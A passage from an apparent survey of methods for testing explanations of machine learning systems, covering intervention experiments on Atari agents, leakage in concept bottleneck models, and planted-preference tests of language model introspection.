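The amount of retraining needed depends on how late in training the prior enters. Shrestha and colleagues only fine-tuned an existing model in each arm, and for HINT they used human attention maps that covered 9% of the training data. Even so, two methods with four kinds of cue and five runs of each come to 40 short training runs per dataset. Bhambri and colleagues trained a small set of added weights on a single GPU. Valmeekam and colleagues trained their small models from scratch, for 250,000 steps per arm.

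Each arm needs several runs because results vary with the seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data. If accuracy varies between runs with standard deviation σ, and each arm has n runs, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two arms is about

t × σ × √(2/n)

where t is a multiplier from standard statistical tables. With five runs per arm, t is about 2.3, so a standard deviation of 1 point gives a margin of about 1.5 points. With 20 runs per arm, the margin falls to about 0.6. A study that wants to show that the content of a prior adds nothing needs a narrow margin, because two arms can look equal simply because the experiment was too small to separate them.

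The maze results show how much seeds can matter. On mazes with randomly placed walls, a model trained on correct traces solved 56.2% with one seed and 64.9% with another. Training on swapped traces raised those figures to 89.1% and 86.8%, and a fresh shuffle of the traces gave 86.4%. A lead of more than 20 points in both comparisons is probably real. The 3.4-point lead for swapped traces with the small model in the earlier table could easily be due to chance.

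Only large developers can repeat the training of a leading language model, and even they will rarely do so to check an explanation. A practical compromise is to vary only the last stage of training, as Valmeekam and colleagues did with Qwen3-8B. However, the model trained without the prior at that stage still retains whatever it absorbed earlier. Qwen3-8B solved 99.7% of mazes of the training type after learning from solutions alone, and the researchers suspect that it had seen maze problems before. Training a small model from scratch avoids this problem but may give a different answer, as the two halves of the maze table show.

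If the developer has saved copies of the model from training, an evaluator can compare the copies from just before and just after the prior entered. McGrath and colleagues compared saved copies to see when each concept appeared. The later copy has had more training of every kind, so the comparison works best when the stage between the two copies is short and contains little besides the prior. Using networks with random weights takes even less compute, but they lack everything the model learned, not just the human prior.

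An evaluator with access only to the finished model can scramble its reasoning as it runs. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) describes removing all the ordinary language from a model's mathematical reasoning, shuffling the remaining lines and asking for the answer. The model still got 83% right. Inserting false answers three times as often as the true one made no difference, so the model was not just picking the most frequent number. The shuffled lines included the correct answer, so the experiment tests what the model needs to extract an answer from finished reasoning, but does not show what it needed to reach that answer or which human beliefs it acquired in training.

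## Changing the named concept and observing the behaviour

Control training needs several versions of a system. An evaluator who has only one can still test an explanation of it by changing the concept the explanation names and observing what the system does. If an agent in a game moves left because of a gap in a wall on the left, moving the gap should change where the agent goes. No judge has to find the explanation convincing, so it can't pass just because it is familiar. Evaluators still rely on human beliefs to choose which concept to change and what result to expect, and some of the tests below fall short for that reason.

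### Turning a heat map into a prediction

Researchers seldom run such tests. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims, in 11 of the papers, based on heat maps of agents that play Atari games. In all 46, researchers took the bright areas of the map to be the agent's focus of attention, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 of the claims had further experimental support. For one, this was more heat maps from other runs of the game. For the other two, researchers altered the picture, for example by adding an object, to see how the agent responded.

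Some of the claims were too vague to test. One held that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that would show no misunderstanding had taken place. Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every claim in a standard form:

concept X is salient ⇒ the agent has learned representation R, resulting in behaviour B

In this form, a popular claim about the game Breakout is that the bricks (X) are salient, meaning bright on the heat map, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel through them (R) and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it (B). The evaluator alters X, uses R to decide which alterations should make no difference, and measures B.

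A claim in this form implies that the behaviour should persist if the evaluator keeps the concept and changes its surroundings, and should change if the evaluator changes the concept and keeps the surroundings. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of alteration to keep track of what each one does.

| Intervention | Pixels | State of the game | Concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
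| Distortion | Change | Stays the same | Stays the same | Adding faint noise to the picture |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Stays the same | Mirroring a symmetrical scene |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes unintentionally | Moving the player to a new position |

Most heat maps are made by blurring, greying out or recolouring part of the screen and recording how much the network's output changes. Such a screen would never appear in the game, so the network's reaction to it may reveal little about how the agent plays. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the state of the game and rendered the screen from the new state. They used Toybox, a set of rebuilt Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of every object.

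### The tunnel in Breakout

In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. A tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top rows. One agent learned to dig such a tunnel, and its behaviour is among the best-known examples of agent behaviour that people have explained in human terms. Atrey and colleagues trained their own agent and found that its heat map was bright around the gap in the bricks.

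The researchers then slid the brick pattern sideways. Moving the tunnel a few pixels doesn't change what it is, so if the brightness reflected the tunnel, it should have moved with it and stayed about as strong. Instead, it grew weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right. The paddle had been on the right of the screen, which might have explained the difference, so the researchers also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. They then mirrored the brick pattern alone, and finally the bricks, ball and paddle together. The brightness still did not follow the tunnel, and it depended heavily on the position on the screen.

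This is good evidence against reading the heat map as a sign that the agent spots tunnels, but it doesn't settle whether the agent aims at them. Atrey and colleagues measured the brightness around the gap, not the path of the ball, so they tested the link between X and R but did not test B. An agent could aim at tunnels only on the right side of the screen, which would be a real but narrow skill. To test the behaviour, an evaluator could place the gap at several positions, let the agent play many rallies from each, and count how often the ball heads for the gap. Counting how often the ball heads for the same positions in an unbroken wall would provide a baseline.

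### The score and the enemies in Amidar

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the player must cover every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. The heat maps were bright on the player, as expected, but often just as bright on the score display. Because the game is deterministic, the agent may have used the score to track its place in a familiar sequence of moves.

Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. They averaged over 50 samples of 1,000 steps each. Every alteration affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, and the random and reset scores clearly made it play worse. The brightness on the score display hardly changed. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from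 0.041 to 0.274, and only one of the four was statistically significant.

Atrey and colleagues rightly conclude that a heat map is compatible with more than one account of an agent's behaviour. Here, the map suggested that the agent used the score when choosing a move, and the experiment confirmed it. A human player would ignore the score, so a judge relying on common sense might have rejected what the map suggested. The map was useful for choosing what to test, but it couldn't show how changing the score would affect the agent's behaviour.

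In the third and most intuitive case, enemies near the player seemed to be brighter on the map, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues compared each enemy's brightness with its distance from the player over 1,000 frames and reported no correlation, although one of the five enemies did tend to be brighter when it was closer (a highly significant correlation of −0.275). When the researchers moved the enemies directly, that enemy's correlation shrank to −0.028, and none of the five correlations was distinguishable from zero. Something else in the course of play had apparently made the enemy both close and bright, which would have been hard to tell from watching the game.

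### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary networks to play Pong from the screen. Heat maps for these networks highlighted the ball and both paddles, which is roughly what a person would say matters.

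The researchers also trained agents whose decisions people can read. These agents receive a list of objects and their positions, calculate relations such as the vertical distance between two objects, and choose a move with a decision tree. The tree for Pong compared the agent's paddle with the opponent's paddle and made little use of the ball's position. The opponent's program makes its paddle follow the ball with a small delay, so the paddle's height almost always indicates the ball's height. In a sample of random play, the correlation between the two was 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle's position is more reliable.

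To check this reading, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The table gives scores in ordinary Pong and describes what happened with the opponent hidden. For comparison, a random player scores −20.7 in ordinary Pong and a human scores 14.6.

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Network that sees the screen | 16.4 | Fell to the level of random play |
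| Readable agent with all objects | 17.2 | Fell to the level of random play |
| Readable agent without the opponent | 17.5 | Could still play |

Hiding the opponent is an inconclusive test for the network that sees the screen. That network had never seen a Pong screen with only one paddle, so the unfamiliar picture might have disrupted its play whatever it was relying on. In a second altered game, the opponent stays in view but stops moving after it returns the ball. This breaks the link between paddle and ball without removing anything from the screen, so it is the better test for such a network. Delfosse and colleagues use their results from both altered games to question how faithful the heat maps are.

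For the corrected agent in the last row of the table, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained again. They also removed the objects' colours and several relations they thought irrelevant, so the opponent was not the only difference. The agent learned to win by returning shots that the opponent finds hard to reach, which shows that a player can win without seeing the opponent.

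The correction adds a human prior, the belief that a good Pong player watches the ball. After it, the agent's explanations cannot mention the opponent, and almost any judge will approve of them. The scores in ordinary Pong are 17.2 before the correction and 17.5 after, so only an altered game can show whether the correction mattered. Hiding the opponent is an easy test for the corrected agent, because its input is the same whether or not the opponent is visible. To find out whether the agent tracks the ball, an evaluator would need to alter something else, such as the ball's speed or the angle at which it bounces. The same applies to another remedy the researchers tried, a shaping reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball.

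Delfosse and colleagues took both altered games from HackAtari, a collection of modified Atari games. They also recall an earlier case from CoinRun, a platform game. During training, the coin the agent was meant to reach always lay at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and still ran to the end of the level. A judge who had watched only the original game would have accepted the explanation "It is going for the coin."

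### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

The readable Pong agent is a kind of concept bottleneck. In a typical bottleneck for identifying birds, one network estimates from a photograph whether the bird has a red wing, a hooked beak and so on, and a second, simpler model predicts the species from these estimates. A user can test whether the listed concepts explain the prediction by changing one estimate and seeing whether the predicted species changes.

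This works only if the estimate for "red wing" contains nothing except information about red wings. Concept leakage is the name for information that passes through a concept without belonging to it. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines it using mutual information. I(A; B) is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, often measured in bits. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the model's representation of it and Y the correct final answer. There is leakage about the answer when

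I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Leakage occurs when the model's representation of a concept contains more information about the answer than the concept itself does. Leakage can also occur between concepts, as when the representation of "red wing" contains more information about a bird's beak than whether the bird has red wings does.

*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues. Their model had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and it had only two concepts, "this is a 3" and "this is a 4". The researchers removed every 3 and every 4 from the data, so both concepts were false for every remaining picture. A model that decides from those concepts should do no better than guessing, but this one was right about 69% of the time.

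The definition makes the size of the leak easy to estimate. The true concepts never vary, so I(C; Y) is exactly zero, and anything the model gets from them is leakage. About half the remaining digits are odd, so a guesser starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. A standard result, Fano's inequality, says that a model with error rate e on a two-way choice leaves at most h(e) bits of uncertainty, where

h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

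With e = 0.31, h is about 0.89, so the two concepts must have carried at least 0.11 bits about whether the digit was odd.

They could do so because the first network outputs a probability rather than a yes or no, and the second model receives all the decimal places. A 9 looks a little like a 4 and might get a probability of 0.03, while a 0 might get 0.001. A person would read both as "not a 4", but the second model can learn to treat them differently.

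Lockhart and colleagues confirmed this by repeating the experiment with a different second model. That model was 67.3% accurate when given probabilities, but only 50.5% accurate when each probability was rounded to 0 or 1. They also ran a version that kept the 3s and 4s, which made up a fifth of the data. A model using only the named concepts should get those two digits right and guess on the rest, for an expected accuracy of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. The second model scored 59.6% with rounding and 64.2% with probabilities. This gap is smaller and would be easy to miss without calculating the 60% baseline.

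Rounding can lower accuracy, because real uncertainty about a concept can be useful. In one artificial dataset, the concept was ambiguous for every example of one class, so being unsure was a good clue to the class. Rounding lowered accuracy on this dataset from 99.7% to 51.9%. Lockhart and colleagues raised it to 95.2% by running the first network many times with random parts switched off, rounding each result and averaging the rounded results. On the odd-or-even task without 3s and 4s, accuracy with the same method stayed at 50.2%. Averaging without rounding gave 64.9%, so that version still leaked information.

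### Testing a bottleneck for leakage

Shuffling the concepts is the easiest test to design. The evaluator trains the first network on concept labels taken from other pictures, then trains the second model as usual. The shuffled labels carry no information about the picture, so if the second model still does better than guessing, the bottleneck must be passing information other than the named concepts. Shuffling a finished model's concept estimates between pictures is also useful. If the model still predicts well with another picture's estimates, information must be bypassing the bottleneck.

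Another test keeps only the concepts that ought to be useless. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, turned this into a score. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, weakest first. They then train two simple classifiers on the first ℓ concepts, one using the model's estimates and the other using the true values, and compare their F₁ scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect:

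gap(ℓ) = F₁ with the model's estimates − F₁ with the true values

A positive gap means the estimates contain something the real concepts do not. The leakage score is the average of the positive gaps over every ℓ, rescaled so that its maximum is 1.

Debole and colleagues applied it to bottlenecks that learned their concepts from human labels and to others that learned them from AI models. The table includes two of the second kind. LF-CBM takes its concept labels from CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a phrase, and VLG-CBM takes them from an object detector. Each cell gives the F₁ score for the final answer, followed by the leakage score.

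| Source of concept labels | Coloured 3D shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People or the dataset itself | 0.99, leakage 0.18 | 0.95, leakage 0.41 | 0.69, leakage 0.10 |
| CLIP (LF-CBM) | 0.96, leakage 0.64 | 0.99, leakage 0.53 | 0.68, leakage 0.01 |
| Object detector (VLG-CBM) | 0.52, leakage 0.06 | 0.98, leakage 0.92 | 0.60, leakage 0.02 |

On the face images, where the task was to predict gender from attributes such as hair colour and glasses, every model leaked a good deal, including the one trained on human labels. This leakage cannot be detected from the final answers alone. VLG-CBM got nearly all of them right but had the highest leakage in the table.

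A low score is harder to interpret. VLG-CBM's 0.06 on the shapes only means that its concepts contained little useful information of any kind, since its answers were barely better than guesses. LF-CBM scored 0.01 on birds, although its concept estimates were much less accurate than those of the model trained on human labels (0.25 against 0.91 on the researchers' measure). It still named the species almost as well, so it must have had some other source of information. The score is probably near zero because the true bird concepts are so informative that no estimate could beat them, which means the gap is never positive. An evaluator should therefore read the leakage score together with the accuracy of the concepts.

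The remaining test is to replace a model's wrong concept estimates with the true values by hand, which should improve its answers if they depend on its concepts. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, corrected concepts in random order on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The table shows the share of photographs each model classified correctly.

| Model | No corrections | 10 corrections | 50 corrections |
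|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts rounded to yes or no | 86.8% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| Park's model, also with yes-or-no concepts | 87.7% | 88.5% | 89.9% |
| LF-CBM | 86.7% | 85.1% | 77.8% |

Before any corrections, the three models perform almost equally well. LF-CBM then loses nearly nine points as its concepts are corrected, which suggests that its second stage had learned to rely on quirks in the first stage's scores rather than on the concepts they stand for. Two features of the experiment weaken this conclusion. LF-CBM uses continuous scores, so a "yes" has to be converted to a number, and a poor choice of number could lower performance by itself. The "true" concepts for these photographs also came from CLIP rather than from people, so some of the corrections were presumably wrong.

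### The dispute over harmless leakage

Until recently, most researchers treated leakage as a defect to remove. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that removing it makes bottlenecks useless in practice, because nobody can list every concept that a task needs. A model that must recognise reptiles without a concept for scales will fail unless the missing information reaches it another way.

His main example uses a bird task with only 22 concepts. A bottleneck trained to prevent leakage named the right species 47.6% of the time. A second model, with the same 22 concepts plus 500 unlabelled numbers that could carry any information, named the right species 73.3% of the time. The second model estimated the concepts about as accurately as the first, and it improved more when people corrected those estimates.

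Not every leaky model behaves this well. Some of those he tested did not improve at all when given true concepts. He proposes that leakage is benign when two conditions hold. The first, sufficiency, requires the extra part of the representation, R, to hold whatever the picture X reveals about the answer beyond the concepts:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

The vertical bar means "when C is already known". The other condition, localisation, requires each concept's information to be in the part of the representation that changes when someone corrects that concept. To encourage both conditions, he adds a term to the training objective that measures the model's error after every concept is set to its true value. With this term, models that had not responded to corrections began to do so.

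Espinosa Zarlenga later co-wrote *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which proves that the two conditions in his proposal do not guarantee that corrections help. Correcting the concepts can raise the average squared error by an arbitrarily large amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as nearly as one likes.

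For example, suppose a model tends to misread red wings in shaded photographs. Its extra numbers encode whether a photograph is shaded, and the second stage has learned to reverse the red-wing estimate when it is. If a person corrects the estimate, the extra numbers still indicate shade, so the second stage reverses the correct value and the answer gets worse.

Squared error has no upper limit, so the theorem gives no idea of how much harm to expect. Verghese and colleagues got a better idea from an experiment with bird data. They made 80 lists of 50 concepts, trained models on each and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training term, correcting all 50 concepts lowered the average error slightly. But in 91.2% of the orders, the model at some point did worse than it had with no corrections. This matters because a user will rarely check all 50 concepts.

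The harm was common but small. At the worst point in a sequence of corrections, the error averaged 0.0054 above its starting value, while models trained without the term ended up 0.0198 above it after all 50 corrections. Verghese and colleagues then added another term, which penalises any single correction that raises the error. This reduced the average rise at the worst point to 0.0004 and the share of correction orders with a harmful point to 51.4%, while accuracy barely changed (78.1% against 78.2%).

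Leakage can clearly improve accuracy, and with suitable training it does little damage to corrections. The case that it is harmless to explanations is weaker. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that when the list of concepts is incomplete, no bottleneck, leaky or not, can fully explain its predictions. That is true of explaining why the bird belongs to its species. But if a model decides from 22 yes-or-no concepts and nothing else, those concepts fully account for how its second stage reached the answer, even when the answer is wrong. For the leaky model, a list of the same 22 concepts leaves out whatever raised its accuracy by 26 points.

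He replies in part by comparing the two models' weights. For each species, the leaky model and the leak-free model shared about 4.3 of their five largest weights, close to the 4.5 shared by two copies of the leak-free model trained from different random starts. The overlap shows that the leaky model gives the named concepts a similar role, but not that its predictions depend mostly on them, since 500 small weights can add up to a large effect. A more informative test would be to replace the 500 numbers with their averages and count how many predictions change.

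Training on corrections also affects what a correction test can show. A model trained with true concepts will respond well to them because of that training. The response is real, and sounding plausible isn't enough to produce it. But the test measures what the model does with corrected concepts, while the explanation being evaluated is about a decision the model made without them. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with his new term, but didn't train it to predict concepts, and treated some of its internal numbers as if they were concepts. The network still became responsive to corrections.

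### What changing a concept can miss

An alteration can produce an input that the system would never otherwise receive, as with a blurred patch on a screen, a Pong game with one paddle, and many hand corrections. Birds with a black crown usually have a black throat too. If a user corrects the crown and leaves a wrong estimate for the throat, the second stage receives a combination that may match no real bird. Verghese and colleagues suspect that such combinations cause much of the harm they observed, even when the list of concepts is complete.

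Park's model deals with this by updating the other concepts automatically. It assumes that each picture belongs to one of several hidden types, such as "uniformly black bird", and that concepts are independent within a type. When a user corrects a concept, the model multiplies each type's probability by the probability of the corrected value under that type, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It uses these new probabilities to re-estimate the other concepts. On one bird dataset, five corrections raised accuracy to 96.9%, compared with 76.8% for a bottleneck that changes only the corrected concept.

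That clearly helps someone who wants the right species, but it creates a fat-hand problem for someone testing an explanation. If correcting the crown also changes the throat, and the predicted species then changes, either the crown or the throat could be responsible. To isolate the effect of the crown, an evaluator has to switch off the automatic updates and accept an odd-looking bird, or find real photographs of birds that differ only in the crown.

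Overdetermination is a problem here too, because removing one cause may change nothing if another can produce the same behaviour. If the Pong agent had used both the ball and the opponent and could have managed with either, hiding the opponent would have done no harm, and a careless evaluator would have concluded that the agent ignored it. This problem is especially likely in bottlenecks with extra unlabelled numbers. Setting "red wing" to false in the bottleneck may change nothing because the extra numbers carry the same information. Recolouring the wing in the photograph would change both the "red wing" value and the extra numbers. If recolouring the wing changes the answer but editing the bottleneck value doesn't, there is probably a second route. Blocking either route alone may change nothing, so the evaluator also has to block both at once.

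An evaluator can also fail to think of the right concept. Pong is a standard test for learning agents, yet Delfosse and colleagues describe the agents' reliance on the opponent as previously unknown. They found it because one of their agents had a readable decision tree. Anyone working only from heat maps and common sense would have varied the ball. In a simulated game, an evaluator can guard against this by altering every object and number the game tracks, including those no sensible player would use, such as Amidar's score display. Photographs and text come with no such list of things to alter. The best available check on a method of searching for concepts is to try it on models with hidden causes that the experimenter has built in, and count how many it finds.

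## Testing explanations on models with planted reasons

A planted reason is a cause of behaviour that an experimenter builds into a test model so that there is a correct explanation to find. The evaluator runs an explanation method on the model and counts how many planted reasons the method finds. The design works best with reasons that people would not guess, such as a preference for flats with little daylight, because an explanation that repeats what most people want is then wrong.

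The experiment has five steps:

1. Draw the reason at random, so that nobody can guess it from general knowledge.
2. Train the model on examples of behaviour that follows from the reason, without ever stating the reason.
3. Check on new cases that the model's behaviour follows the reason. No explanation can reveal a preference that the model failed to learn.
4. Collect the explanations in a separate context (for a chatbot, a fresh conversation), so that the model cannot infer its reasons from its own earlier choices.
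5. Compare the explanations with the measured behaviour, then do the same for a copy of the model without the planted reason, as a baseline.

Li and colleagues used the first step when they tested verbalizers by shuffling facts among invented people. Planting reasons in a model applies the same step to the causes of its decisions.

### One hundred agents with random preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ran all five steps on two OpenAI language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 agents who each make one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chooses between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differ in the same five attributes. For each agent, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and +100. The agent picks the option with the higher score:

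score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Each w is the weight on an attribute, and each x is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled so that attributes are comparable. The numbers below are a made-up example of one choice between flats.

| Attribute | Weight | Flat A | Flat B | Contribution to B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | −70 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 42 |
| Ceiling height | 20 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −2 |
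| Natural light | −10 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Quiet | 90 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 45 |
| Walkability | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Flat B wins by 91 points, and its small size contributed almost as much to that margin as its quietness. Most people would correctly cite the quiet, but they would say Macbeth chose the flat despite its being small and dark.

Plunkett and colleagues trained both models on 50 choices for each agent, 5,000 in all. These examples never included the weights. The models then made 50 new choices per agent, and the researchers used logistic regression to find the weights that best fit those choices. They also asked the models, in a fresh conversation each time, to imagine making a choice and report only how heavily they were weighting each attribute. They averaged ten reports per agent. The table gives the correlations.

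| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights and weights measured from choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Model's reports and measured weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Untrained model's reports and the same measured weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model's reports after training on accurate reports, and measured weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The reports contain information about the choices, but with a correlation of 0.54, they account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. Anyone relying on a report about a single attribute would often be misled.

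Plunkett and colleagues compared the reports with the measured weights, which may differ from the random ones. This leaves a little room for guessing, because where training fell short, the model may have kept some ordinary preferences that a guesser could name. This matters very little, since the untrained models' reports scored only 0.10 and −0.01.

### Why the weights are random and the agents held out

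A guess can match random numbers only by luck, but high correlations often arise by luck in small samples. For a single agent with five weights, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a report's correlation of 0.54 could easily be due to chance. For 500 weights, the standard deviation is about 0.045, and 0.54 is twelve times that.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows how a target that is not random can make a test of introspection misleading. Earlier researchers had computed labels from a Llama model's activations as it read short descriptions of actions, some of them unethical. The model could learn to predict these labels from a few examples, which looked like knowledge of its own activations. But the labels largely followed the ordinary meaning of the sentences. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethics labels that defined which pattern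 of activations to predict, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the most common answer.

The rise from 0.54 to 0.74 came from a second round of training. Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on examples of accurate reports for 50 of the agents and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. The models could not simply have repeated numbers from training, because no training text contained the weights of the agents they were tested on.

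Some of the improvement could still come from learning how to answer. An untrained model may be less likely to give large negative weights to things people usually like, and examples of accurate reports would correct that for every agent. Training on reports shuffled among the agents would show how much of the improvement comes from this.

This training also improved reports about 100 new agents without planted preferences, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. But these agents' preferences were not set by random weights, so common beliefs might be enough to guess them. When GPT-4o picks a cereal for Jean Valjean, it presumably follows common beliefs about cereal, and so would anyone guessing at its reasons. A prior-only baseline is needed to show how much of the 0.71 required access to the model.

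### Has the model stored a fact or described a process?

Training on Macbeth's choices may have separately changed how the model chooses for Macbeth and what it writes when asked about Macbeth's preferences. The model's report would then be accurate without depending on the process it describes. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, call this causal bypassing and acknowledge that it could affect their own experiment. Singh and colleagues consider that experiment the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but raise the same objection, that the model may be retrieving a stored fact about its preferences instead of monitoring a decision.

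The difference matters when behaviour changes. If a new instruction made the model care less about quiet, the stored fact would stay the same, so the model's report would become false. Morris and Plunkett likewise expect stored self-knowledge to fail in unfamiliar situations, because training cannot supply a fact for every situation.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models, whose weights are public, to look for a shared cause inside the model. The models were trained only on choices. The largest model learned to act on its planted preferences well before it learned to report them accurately. After 1,000 training steps, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the planted random weights, but its reports had a correlation of only about 0.25 with its choices. By step 3,000, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller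 models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report accurately, and in two of them the reports correlated negatively with the choices.

Atkinson and colleagues then taught the early and late versions of the largest model one new character at a time, using a small set of added weights. They kept 32 pairs in which both versions chose well but only the later one reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the added weights contributed to choosing and how much to reporting. They then compared the two patterns using cosine similarity, where 1 means an exact match. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

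These contributions are estimates, so the researchers also intervened. They found the parts that mattered most for one task, switched off all the others and tested the model on the other task. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the full effect. In these models, choosing and reporting seem to use many of the same parts. If so, the stored fact is also part of the decision process, and changing it should alter both the choice and the report. That is most of what an evaluator needs, though it does not meet Singh and colleagues' stricter condition for introspection, that the model represents its own processing as such.

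The measure works better for groups than for single models, because the scores of accurate and inaccurate reporters overlap. Their standard deviations were 0.26 for accurate reporters and 0.10 for inaccurate ones. If both groups' scores followed a bell curve, a cut-off of 0.21 would pass about 69% of accurate reporters and 10% of inaccurate ones. A pass would then have a likelihood ratio of about 7, which is useful but far from conclusive. Every accurate reporter in the comparison was also built on the later version and every inaccurate one on the earlier version, so some of the difference may reflect the extra training.

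A more direct test is to change a model's internal state and check whether its report changes to match. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, using a much simpler state than a preference. They trained small language models to report the activation of a single neuron at a given word. After ordinary training, the reports closely tracked the neuron's natural values. But when the researchers overwrote the value while the model was running, reports on neurons in late layers were no better than chance unless the word was near the end of the text. The models had apparently been estimating the value from other signals that usually accompany it.

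Tang and colleagues largely fixed this by training on overwritten values as well:

loss = w × error on natural values + (1 − w) × error on overwritten values + penalty for drifting from the original model

Here w sets the balance between the two kinds of example. The reports then followed the overwritten values much better and also became more accurate on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali. The skill did not carry over to neurons or layers left out of training. The method would also be hard to apply to a preference for quiet flats, because nobody knows how to overwrite a preference as cleanly as a single number.

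### Cues that the user does not suspect

Plunkett and colleagues named the five attributes in their question, so the models only had to supply the numbers. Someone checking a real system may not know which attributes to ask about. For example, a hospital's model might read X-rays partly by the label in the corner without any of the staff having thought of it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help in that situation. A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task. The researchers planted three such cues in image classifiers: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. In one case, they pasted the tag onto every hand X-ray from children in one age group. To check that a model had learned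 a cue, they took pictures that the model had assigned to other classes and added the cue:

spurious score = share of these pictures that the model now assigns to the cue's class

A model counted as relying on the cue if it scored above 0.85. The comparison models were normal models that scored below 0.1 for all three cues.

For the tag on hand X-rays, heat maps from four methods were scored on their similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, with a maximum score of 1. Heat maps for models that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81. But those for normal models, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a bright tag on a heat map is weak evidence that the model uses it. For the blurred background, heat maps scored only 0.13 to 0.21 even for models that relied on it.

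Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge a classifier of dog breeds. Participants saw its predictions either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: a heat map, a list of the training pictures that had most influenced the prediction, or scores from TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on concepts that someone has chosen to test. The researchers warned one of two groups about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median answer to how likely people were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

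| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Model with cue, no warning | Model with cue, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for users who did not already suspect the cue. However, among people who had no warning, those who saw heat maps or TCAV scores gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, which is neutral, while those who saw no explanation gave it a 4. The lower rating may reflect some unease, but it would probably not stop a hospital from using the model. The influential training pictures seem to have made people equally cautious about good and bad models.

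TCAV succeeded, but it tests only the concepts someone supplies. A person has to think of the hospital tag before TCAV can show that the model relies on it.

A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation methods on unknown cues, and argues that some of the methods may be effective after all. Even if explanations contain information about a cue, people still have to notice it, and the study with 200 participants tested whether they did.

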